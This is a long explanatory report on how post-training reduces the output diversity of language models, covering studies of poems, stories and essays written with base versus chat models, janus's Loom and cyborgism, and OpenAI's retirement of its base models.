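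The poetry test matters more here than the random-number test, because people don't need a language model to pick random numbers. West and Potts asked the larger versions of the base model and two chat models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they entered five randomly chosen poems from each model into three contests, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People recruited online made 60 comparisons per contest, or 720 in all.

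| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests by luck about once in 81 tries. The result is suggestive, but it depends on only 20 poems from each model. Each contest's winner is also the best of 15 poems, which favors a model that writes a few striking poems among many weak ones. This is fairly similar to how people use Loom, where they generate several continuations and keep the ones they like.

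The base model's median poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15 for reader preference. How original readers found a poem had almost no relation to how much they liked it (a rank correlation of −0.08), while pleasantness had a moderate one (0.34). Among the coffee poems, a highly ranked one from the base model was about adenosine and synapses, while the chat models wrote about aroma and morning.

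### Which stage of training removes the variety?

In April 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras published *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the most detailed account of when the loss of diversity happens. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 because its developers released the model at every stage of training. They tested it on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

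They had each model answer the same prompt 16 times. A separate program turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. If *v*ᵢ is the vector for answer *i* and *K* is the number of answers, the diversity score is

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

The score is the average distance between two answers, over all 120 pairs. It is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and about 1 when they are all unrelated. If half of the answers told one story and half told an unrelated one, 64 of the 120 pairs would differ completely, and the score would be 0.53.

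The table shows how much of the base model's score each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | not used |
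| Preference tuning | −4% | −23% | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Share of base diversity kept | 38% | 34% | 93% |

So the cause janus first suspected accounts for little of the lost diversity in these models. The steepest loss happened when the developers fine-tuned Think on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. They then fine-tuned this model on examples from more sources to make Instruct, and diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Preference tuning later removed much of that gain. The initial rise suggests that broader examples help, but Instruct also had a different starting point from Think, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

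West and Potts found instead that the supervised version of Llama was usually the least predictable of the chat models. The two results are compatible if the variety lost at each training stage depends on how narrow that stage's data is and how much variety is left to lose.

On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user comparing two of Think's completions might therefore see few words in common and assume the ideas are different.

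Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many effectively different outputs each set of 16 contained. For stories, the estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished chat models. If we treat these figures as counts of equally likely plots, five completions would contain an average of about 3.7 different plots if they came from the base model and 2.4 if they came from a chat model. Reading more completions helps less with a chat model, because the first few already contain most of its plots. The true gap may be wider, because all the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, well below the 1.0 that the developers recommend for the base model.

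### How post-training changes a story

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines changes within a story, which comparisons between separate stories don't show. It truncated short stories at four points and had models write the rest. The models were the base version of the larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and the versions after each stage of post-training. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, with smaller sets from writing workshops and a public website.

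To measure how a story moves between themes, they converted each sentence to a vector and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean. Jumps of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give a value of 0.35, while four equal jumps give zero. Human writers tend to stay on a subject for a while and then change it abruptly, so their stories have a higher value than a story that drifts at a steady rate. For the *New Yorker* stories, the results were as follows:

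| Version | Variation in jumps, compared with the human text | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0% lower | 6.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.1% lower | 0.8 |
| After preference tuning | 22.2% lower | 0.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 22.2% lower | 0.5 |

On average, the final model jumped slightly further between themes than the human writers did, but its jumps were more alike.

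The change between the first two rows is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the prompt format. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions received it inside a chat format with an instruction to continue. The format stays the same from the second row on, so the further change from 15.1% to 22.2% is better evidence about training.

The result most relevant to Loom is how much style varied among the five continuations each model wrote for the same opening. After supervised fine-tuning, it varied 83% as much as in the base model, and after the later training stages, only about 40% as much. The finished model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from the public website, although the human endings were very different.

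But the base model was not a close match for human writing either. Its style varied six times as much between stories as the human writers' did, and Li and colleagues describe it as writing in too many directions at once. It was also far too dramatic:

| Share of sentences | Human | Base model | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
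| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

In Li and colleagues' figures, the final model was closer than the base model to the human share for conflict and for surprise, and about equally far from it for neutral sentences. These figures don't support their claim that post-training overshot and left the model further from human writing on each of these measures. This weakens one of their arguments against the idea that post-training works like a good editor, toning down an overwrought draft. Their other, stronger argument is that the chat model's continuations least resembled stories from *The New Yorker*, which has professional editors.

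No readers judged the stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reader would notice a 22% difference in the unevenness of topic jumps. Post-training also lowered this measure in three other model families, so the effect is not limited to OLMo.

### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

A model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum has more variety than one that gives the right answer ten times. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program could check them. A loss of variety that remained among correct answers would mean post-training had narrowed the model's range, rather than mainly removing mistakes.

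| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems | 38% |
| Writing functions from a description | under 10% |

Errors therefore made up over nine tenths of the lost variety on the last task and more than a third on mathematics. A person who wants working code would be right to prefer the less varied model.

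The same is true of much of the variety in fiction, if GPT-4.1 mini is a good judge. Karouzos and colleagues had this chat model compare stories from the base model with stories from the finished chat models, and it picked the chat models' stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task, won only about half of their comparisons.

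A chat model used as a judge may favor the kind of writing that chat models produce. It also compares only one pair at a time, so it can't account for the next 15 stories having the same plot. But the human readers in West and Potts's contests also preferred a chat model's poem on three topics out of four, so the judge's bias probably isn't the only reason chat models win. For someone who wants one finished story and doesn't plan to read alternatives, the chat model is the better choice.

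Whether base models are more varied depends on whether you count all the outputs or only the good ones. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories with 16 different plots, but only three are readable, while a chat model writes 15 readable stories that share five plots. The base model has more plots overall, but the chat model has more among the readable stories, five to three. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shypula and others that found this kind of reversal, in which preference-tuned models were more diverse when only high-quality outputs were counted.

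This is a serious problem for the idea that a Loom user gets more from an erratic model. The benefit depends on how many different good completions remain after the user discards the bad ones. The base model did benefit from repeated attempts at school mathematics problems. It got only 56% right on a single attempt, against 93% for Think, but taking the most common of its 16 answers improved its accuracy by 24%, which still left it behind Think. The same procedure improved Think's accuracy by 0.4%, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same. Nearly every model tested, including the base, had at least one correct answer among its 16 on 94–97% of the problems.

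No comparable test exists for research ideas. A program can't check them, and the most common idea is rarely the one a researcher needs.

### Why does post-training narrow the output?

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, explain the loss by separating what a reply is about from how it is written. If *x* is the request, *y* the reply and *z* the choice of content, such as a story's setting and characters, then

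$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

*R* is the probability of each choice of content, and *Q* is the probability of the wording given that content. Developers want post-training to change *Q*, so that the model writes a proper story when asked. But fine-tuning on example replies also changes *R*. If most of the examples are about a kind girl in a village, the model learns to write well but also becomes more likely to choose that subject.

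To test whether narrow training data makes a model's writing less varied, researchers fine-tuned a small model on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's own stories covered fewer topics when the training stories did. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, because the researchers controlled how narrow the data was.

The theory also explains why size affects base and chat models differently. Springer and colleagues had Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and used another model to label features such as setting and genre. The stories became more varied with size among base models but less varied among chat models, probably because a larger model can match its training examples more closely, including their narrow range of subjects. When Springer and colleagues trained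 models themselves, using more examples had a similar effect.

Human raters probably contribute too. If they favor familiar text, preference tuning makes models more likely to produce it. A 2025 paper by Zhang and others attributes much of the problem to this tendency. The poetry contests are consistent with that explanation, since readers tended to prefer pleasant poems and didn't rate poems higher for being original.

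*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, adds a commercial reason why developers tolerate the loss of variety. The default answer gets better, and casual users see only one answer at a time, while the sameness is visible only across many. According to the page, developers also often use ChatGPT's output to build competing models, so even models trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback end up imitating its sameness. A base model could do the same if its pretraining data included enough of ChatGPT's writing, so skipping post-training may not avoid the problem entirely.

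### Can a chat model get its variety back?

To get more varied answers to the question about bugs, janus tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the usual template at first, but soon turned into gibberish.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a chat model gives its usual next word a probability of 99%, one good alternative 0.95%, and shares the remaining 0.05% equally among 50,000 words that make no sense. Applying the temperature formula gives these probabilities:

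| Temperature | Usual word | Good alternative | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 82% |

As the temperature rises, the good alternative's probability never gets above a few percent, because the probabilities of nonsense words grow faster and there are so many of them. Software can block the least likely words, but it can't easily distinguish unlikely good words from unlikely bad ones. Springer and colleagues found much the same in small models after ordinary fine-tuning. Higher temperatures made the models' stories worse and, past a certain point, did not make them more varied.

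Another approach is to ask for several answers in one reply, which can help because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and others proposed in 2025, the model lists several responses with an estimated probability for each. Springer and colleagues tested a simpler version, asking for several different stories without the probabilities. The stories became more varied, but were still substantially less varied than those from the base models. Having the model brainstorm ideas before writing did not close the gap either.

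This makes it doubtful that Verbalized Sampling fully restores a base model's variety, although a test without the probabilities isn't conclusive. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, list the method among proposals that often fail to generalize, but they did not test it. The method also suits Loom poorly, because it is easy to request a list of five short answers, but a Loom user repeatedly wants five ways to continue from the middle of a sentence.

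Matthews and Hamilton had 16 chat models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of each model's poems, and Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of each model's words accounted for 46–62% of word occurrences (counting each word once per poem), compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton are nevertheless fairly optimistic about what chat models can still do.

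That last comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, while the human collection has 1,442. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. The study also didn't test any base models, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

Matthews and Hamilton's results for rare words are more hopeful. Even the model with the smallest range used nearly 3,800 different words in rhymes. They conclude that the models can write more varied poems but seldom do, and advise users to make specific and unusual requests. In 2022, janus also found that prompts could make a model's output more varied. text-davinci-002 produced random numbers more evenly than davinci did when the prompt looked like a session with the programming language Python. A prompt full of very different examples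 also made its descriptions of the shapes of letters less repetitive. Such prompts work case by case, and the user first has to notice that the output lacks variety.

Changing how developers train the model may work better. Springer and colleagues added short tags to the pretraining texts, giving details such as topic, place and people. In post-training, they taught the model to write a good reply for a given set of tags, but mostly excluded the tags from the penalty so that it would not learn to use only those common in the examples. Given a request, the finished model generates tags, then writes a reply to match. In the notation above, this changes *Q* and leaves *R* mostly as it was in pretraining.

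| Diversity of stories (entropy) | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The largest of these models recovered about 85% of the lost diversity, and the smaller ones 73% and 56%. The method barely affected accuracy. The largest model solved 36.4% of school mathematics problems, compared with 35.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the method works poorly on a model whose pretraining did not include the tags, so developers cannot simply apply it to an existing chat model. Springer and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning and did not test whether the variety would survive preference tuning. In Olmo's Instruct model, preference tuning removed almost a quarter of the base model's diversity.

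## Do people write and think better with a base model?

Nobody has shown that people write or think better with a base model. The best evidence suggests that people's essays are about as varied when they write with a base model as when they write alone, and more alike when they write with a chat model. But a model can produce very varied text and still be bad at helping a writer.

### Essays written alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT

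Padmakumar and He (2023) ran the most direct comparison in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 freelancers in the United States, all native English speakers with experience of writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three argumentative essays on different topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The writer wrote one essay alone, one with davinci (base GPT-3) and one with text-davinci-003 (which Padmakumar and He call InstructGPT), in random order. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics in each setting.

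When writers pressed the tab key, they saw five continuations of up to 30 tokens each. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. They used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally, requesting suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepting one about 70% of the time. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in the essays written with it, and InstructGPT supplied 32%.

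To compare the arguments, Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay in about seven key points. They measured how similar each essay was to the other nine on its topic, in wording and meaning. They also grouped key points that overlapped heavily and counted each group as one distinct point.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points, by wording | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
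| Similarity of key points, by meaning | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| Similarity of whole essays, by wording | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in either other setting and had significantly fewer distinct key points. The essays written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly from those people wrote alone. InstructGPT's effect was modest. With nearly 700 key points per setting, the fourth row works out to roughly 645 distinct points from people writing alone, 635 with GPT-3 and 600 with InstructGPT.

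Most of the loss came from the text InstructGPT contributed. Its five suggestions had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's, and they often echoed the question. For example, the phrase "on animal welfare when humans" appeared 12 times in the InstructGPT essays. The phrases writers typed themselves were about as repetitive in all three settings.

InstructGPT did not seem to make people's own writing more uniform, which is reassuring about chat models. The evidence is less encouraging for base models, because essays written with GPT-3 were no more varied than essays people wrote alone. They probably would have been if GPT-3's stranger suggestions had prompted writers to have more unusual ideas of their own.

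The experiment also doesn't prove that GPT-3 had no effect. The essays written with GPT-3 fell between the other two sets on most measures. When Padmakumar and He grouped key points more loosely, 54% were distinct in the solo essays, 51% with GPT-3 and 49% with InstructGPT, so the GPT-3 essays were closer to the InstructGPT essays than to the solo ones. The statistical tests on similarity probably also overstate certainty, because they treat the scores as independent even though each essay's score depends on the nine others on its topic.

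There is very little evidence about quality. Padmakumar and He rated only ten essays from each setting, one per topic, which is enough to detect only a large difference. Essays averaged 3.95 for depth of discussion when people wrote alone, 3.85 with GPT-3 and 3.80 with InstructGPT. There was no clear difference in relevance or grammar either.

Both models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Newer chat models still produce less varied text than their base models, so the direction of the result would probably hold. The size of the effect could change a lot, because people may accept far more text from a model that writes much better.

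### Answers, crosswords and conversation

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, tested davinci on a wider range of tasks, alongside an earlier post-trained model, text-davinci-001, and two others. In one task, 342 people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and chemistry. Each person could consult one of the models on half of the questions. The post-trained model was much more useful:

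| With the model's help | davinci | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 48% | 69% |
| Requests per question | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The interface sent the model only what the user typed, so davinci often received a bare question, which base models handle badly. Some people worked this out, and one davinci user reported that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. These users had no training and saw one completion at a time, so the result is weak evidence about how an expert would do with Loom. It does show how a base model hinders someone who has not learned to frame requests as unfinished documents.

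In a second task, 350 people worked on crosswords. They got 55% of the letters right with davinci and 63% with text-davinci-001, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they rated davinci as much less helpful and enjoyable. Accuracy was lowest (47%) with text-babbage-001, a small post-trained model, yet users rated it slightly more helpful than davinci. All the models produced false statements. For example, text-babbage-001 gave the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup, and text-davinci-001 gave Richard Nixon as a vice president who resigned. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook the small model's fluent, confident errors for help. Users' opinions of a model are therefore weak evidence about whether it improves their work.

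davinci did better in conversation, where the prompt included example dialogues that showed it what kind of text to continue. Users judged 92% of its replies to be specific to what they had said, compared with 83% for text-davinci-001. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the line "I have a cat". All five of the post-trained model's replies asked for the cat's name. davinci's five were all different, though one was "This sentence is false." Users still found more of the post-trained model's replies interesting (36% against 27%).

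The most encouraging result for base models came from writing metaphors. People working with davinci spent the least time and made the fewest requests per sentence, although they edited text-davinci-001's suggestions slightly less. Metaphors are short and open-ended, and the writer can see at once whether one works, so a bad suggestion wastes little time.

### What studies of chat models add

Most later studies of co-writing use only chat models, so they can show how the interface affects writers but not whether a base model would be better. The label "Base" doesn't always mean a base model. In the user study in *DiscoverLLM* (2026), the "Base" group wrote with Qwen3-8B, which is a chat model.

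In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write essays alone, with sentences suggested by a language model, and with suggested paragraphs. They call the model "GPT-3 DaVinci", but their settings list text-davinci-002, which is post-trained. On a seven-point scale, suggested sentences lowered the rated quality of the essays by 0.29 compared with writing alone, while suggested paragraphs raised it by 0.18. Writers also felt somewhat less ownership of essays they had written with the model.

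The sentence suggestions were at most 30 tokens long, as in Padmakumar and He's experiment, which may therefore have tested both models in a format that doesn't help writers much. Loom users often generate longer passages, so they might benefit more, but they might also adopt more of the model's ideas.

Some evidence supports keeping several versions in view. *ABScribe* (2023) describes an editor in which writers instruct a language model to vary a passage and then compare the versions in place. Twelve writers reported a workload 1.2 standard deviations lower than with a common alternative. Neither this test nor Ye and colleagues' test of their conceptual multiverse included a base model. *TreeWriter* (2026) also has a tree, but its branches are the parts of one document, not alternative continuations.

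A writing tool can improve each person's work and still leave a group with fewer ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories passed along a chain of human writers with stories passed along a chain of AI writers. The 227 raters found the AI stories more creative, but the human stories were much less alike. Similarly, if a hundred researchers consult the same chat model, each may write a better memo while the group explores fewer approaches. A base model could be worth using if its suggestions were more varied and good enough to pursue, even if it did not improve any one person's work.

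### What janus got from GPT-3

A core claim of *Cyborgism* is that GPT models are already useful for alignment research. In the appendix, janus is more cautious, writing that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful". janus had used it to draft posts from outlines, try out new framings and generate proposals for training AI systems with feedback. It was not good enough to help much with technical work such as formalizing an idea, and it had not even helped much with writing the post that introduced simulators.

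janus describes the indirect benefits as extremely helpful. Besides teaching janus how such models behave, months of practice had made it easier to notice strange behavior and, janus expected, to steer stronger models later.

This is one enthusiast's testimony, but researchers have since measured part of what it describes, the sameness that janus noticed in post-trained models. That supports the view that long, hands-on use is a good way to find things worth studying. It does not show that a base model helps people solve alignment problems, and janus found the sameness by using a post-trained model as well as base models.

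janus was also an unusual user, who mostly wanted GPT-3 to make things up. In a research memo, someone has to find every invented detail and remove it.

### How long does it take to read the completions?

Eight completions of 100 words each come to 800 words. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, a user needs 3.2 minutes to read them at each branch point, before choosing or editing anything. The last column shows how good the chosen completion would be on average if the user always recognized the best one.

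| Completions of 100 words | Minutes of reading | Average percentile of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 67th |
| 5 | 2.0 | 83rd |
| 8 | 3.2 | 89th |
| 20 | 8.0 | 95th |

Writers in Padmakumar and He's study took about 15 minutes per essay, and their solo essays averaged 376 words, so they wrote about 25 words a minute. At that speed, writing 100 words takes 4 minutes. Reading eight completions to get 100 words therefore saves less than a minute, and checking a single doubtful claim could easily take that long.

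A user can often reject a completion after its first sentence. If the user rejects four of the eight after 20 words, the reading drops to 480 words, or 1.9 minutes. Loom is still unlikely to make someone write much faster. Any major benefit would have to come from better passages, or from ideas the user would not have had alone.

### What would settle the question for research ideas?

The evidence favors post-trained models for answering factual questions, following precise instructions and producing a single finished text. Base models are better when a group wants its members' writing to stay varied, and perhaps for short, open-ended tasks like writing metaphors. No experiment has compared the two on generating research ideas, the purpose of cyborgism.

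A decisive trial would have to separate the effect of the model from that of the interface. Alignment researchers would work on open problems in four ways: without a model, with a base model in Loom, with the post-trained version of the same model in Loom, and with that post-trained version in an ordinary chat window. Olmo 3 would suit this trial because both its base and post-trained versions are available. Participants would first need weeks of practice with the base model. Otherwise, the trial would mostly measure their inexperience with prompting it. Everyone would get the same number of hours, including time spent reading completions and checking claims.

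Other researchers would then rate the ideas without knowing how they were produced. They should score each participant's best idea and count that participant's distinct good ideas, because averaging all the ideas would penalize a method that deliberately produces many bad ones to find a few good ones. They should also count the distinct good ideas from each condition across all participants.

The trial would need about 64 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions. Having every researcher work in all four ways on different problems would reduce that number considerably. Expert judges can be wrong about new ideas, so the organizers should also check a year or two later which ideas led to useful results.

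## Who can still use a base model?

Anyone can still use a base model if its developer has published the weights, the parameters needed to run it. Most of the models that cyborgism grew out of are no longer available. Researchers who wanted to repeat Padmakumar and He's essay experiment today would have to use an open-weight model, because OpenAI has shut down both models used in the original. The largest open-weight models are expensive to run, and recent ones are often trained partly on examples written for chat assistants.

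### How OpenAI withdrew its base models

janus produced *language ex machina* with code-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered free of charge as part of Codex, a family of models for writing code. It also wrote good prose. The programmer Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people used Codex for all sorts of other purposes.

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. Researchers complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company hadn't realized how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Less than four months later, code-davinci-002 was back on the list of models due to close. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives these dates:

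| Base model | Notice | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | A chat model |
| code-davinci-002 (second notice) | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (post-trained) |
| ada, babbage | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | babbage-002 (base) |
| curie, davinci | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | davinci-002 (base) |
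| babbage-002, davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini (post-trained) |

Business customers who had already set up code-davinci-002 on Microsoft's cloud could keep using it for longer, until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

The replacements for all four original GPT-3 models cost the same or less. OpenAI lists davinci-002 at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what it had charged for davinci, and confirms that the model was not trained to follow instructions. It also rates the model's intelligence as "low". But OpenAI sent people who had relied on code-davinci-002, the stronger model, to one trained to follow instructions, the kind of model Loom users were trying to avoid.

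OpenAI then phased out the replacements too. In October 2024 it stopped letting customers train new versions of them, and in September 2025 it gave a year's notice that it would shut them down. A later version of OpenAI's list no longer shows them as awaiting shutdown, which suggests that it shut them down as planned. Neither version includes GPT-4's base model, since OpenAI never offered it for general use.

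### Who got GPT-4's base model?

OpenAI gave a small number of researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. One of them, janus, described the model in *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and found it far more intelligent than code-davinci-002. It mostly made factual slips on technical subjects, where earlier base models had written a lot of nonsense. janus generated four completions of 100 tokens at a time. At least one was nearly always worth continuing, and often all four contained correct and insightful points.

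janus had been cautious about how much GPT-3 helped with alignment research, but called this model "definitely useful" for the early, exploratory kind. After reading its completions, janus thought that having it in 2020 instead of GPT-3 would have put their own work much further ahead. This is still one expert user's impression. Readers could not check it against the text, because janus was waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs.

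GPT-4's base model was also harder to steer. With earlier base models, janus could reach almost any outcome by choosing among completions. GPT-4's sometimes settled on one interpretation of the prompt and kept to it, and small flaws in the prompt could stop it from continuing normally. In janus's words, this was "slightly like interacting with mode collapsed models", except that the rigidity came from the particular text and not from a fixed personality. Gwern Branwen suggested in reply that a model trained on more and better text would draw stronger conclusions from every detail of a prompt, including details the user didn't intend.

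If that explanation is right, it complicates the cyborgism proposal, which counts ease of redirection among a base model's strengths. Models may be easy to redirect partly because they are weaker. A user with a stronger model would have to write more of the text, or write it more carefully, to get the same control.

Researchers could apparently request access through a grant application. In *Researcher Access Grant*, a user of OpenAI's forum listed the application form's options as GPT-4, GPT-4 fine-tuning and "GPT-4 Base Access". The user was puzzled that it offered only an old model and wanted a newer, cheaper chat model instead.

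At least one published experiment used GPT-4's base model. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had five language models play the governments of simulated nations. The researchers expected the base model to be less precise and less careful about safety than the four post-trained models, so they reported its results separately. Some access seems to have lasted until at least June 2026, when the session recorded in *First Cloth* took place.

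Other leading companies have offered outsiders even less. Anthropic has offered the public only post-trained versions of its Claude models and has not published their weights. Google has also kept the base versions of its Gemini models to itself, but it publishes base versions of Gemma, a family of smaller models.

### Why did OpenAI stop offering them?

OpenAI gave several reasons but did not cite any danger from base models. When users objected to the end of Codex, spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that it had been a free, limited beta with tight usage limits from the start. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, as a replacement that would probably write better code. That recommendation made sense for programmers, but not for people who used Codex to write essays.

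OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, gave a fuller explanation. The company wanted to make better use of its computing capacity and to put most of its effort into its chat interface, which already accounted for 97% of its GPT API usage. It said that structured messages often gave better results than a single block of text and reduced the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model processes. OpenAI had no plans to publicly release new models through the older interface, where the user sends any text and the model continues it.

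That decision mattered more than the closure of any one model, because Loom needs the older kind of interface. At the time, the chat interface didn't return token probabilities, which Loom's block multiverse view displays. OpenAI said it was working on adding them and on making replies less chatty.

The 97% figure shows that most customers preferred chat, but it doesn't measure demand for base models. The other 3% included the InstructGPT models, so the share using base models was even smaller. But customers who wanted a strong base model couldn't buy one, because code-davinci-002 had been officially closed since March and GPT-4's base model had never been available. When OpenAI announced the last shutdown in 2025, it cited declining use. By then davinci-002 was very weak by current standards, so the decline is little evidence of how much demand there was for a better base model.

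Observers have suggested commercial motives as well. Reboot, an online magazine about technology, noted that OpenAI cited safety when it restricted GPT-3 to a paid API, and argued that the restriction also turned out to be lucrative. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape", alongside safety, as a reason for not disclosing the model's size, training data and methods, but that passage does not cover who may use the base model.

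OpenAI may also have worried that competitors would copy its models. A competitor can train its own model on another model's outputs, and a base model's exact probabilities may reveal more about what it learned than a chat model's replies do. This is a guess, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason for any of these shutdowns.

Low demand and scarce computing power seem enough to explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models. They explain less well why it limited access to GPT-4's base model to a few researchers, since it already had a way to serve the model and could have charged a high price. Concerns about misuse or competition are a more plausible explanation for that restriction.

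### Research that nobody can repeat

Three days' notice was also a problem for science. AI as Normal Technology's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a newsletter article written that week, argued that language models had become research infrastructure and that OpenAI was not maintaining it responsibly. If researchers can't reproduce a result with a newer model, they can't tell whether the cause is a difference between the models or an error in the original paper. Software companies usually give months or years of notice before retiring a product.

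The article found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) estimated that the shutdown undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 papers, based on a search of a library of computational linguistics research. Both figures are rough because they count search results. Some of the papers may have only mentioned the model, while others may have depended on it without naming it in the abstract.

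The newsletter criticized Altman's promise to keep Codex available to researchers because applicants had to fill in a form, OpenAI decided who counted as a researcher, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". It also warned that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for just three months, leaving little hope of reproducing work on GPT-4. That warning was too pessimistic. OpenAI did not shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 until March 2026, and it now promises at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown.

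Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, but how much it matters depends on the research question. West and Potts could use Llama instead of OpenAI's old models to show that post-training makes a model more predictable, and this was better evidence than another run on GPT-3 would have been. But nobody can now check janus's remark that code-davinci-002 produced random numbers about as evenly as davinci. It is also no longer possible to generate new completions for *language ex machina* from the model that wrote it, to see how unusual the published text was.

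OpenAI's current research programmes offer little help with getting access to a base model. One gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year and work only on publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a much larger programme, announced in July 2026, for mathematicians and scientists who want to use the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Each participant gets roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription for a year and can invite four colleagues. Axios notes that the programme does not provide the access to weights and training data that researchers who study AI have asked for.

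### What does it take to run an open-weight model?

An open-weight model avoids the problem of sudden shutdowns, because a developer can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. The user does need enough memory to hold all the parameters. If a model has *P* billion parameters and the software stores each one in *b* bits, the parameters take up

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8}\ \text{gigabytes}$$

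Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the memory they need and tends to change the output only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits saves more memory but poses a greater risk to quality.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, smaller version | 7 | 14 GB | 7 GB | 4 GB |
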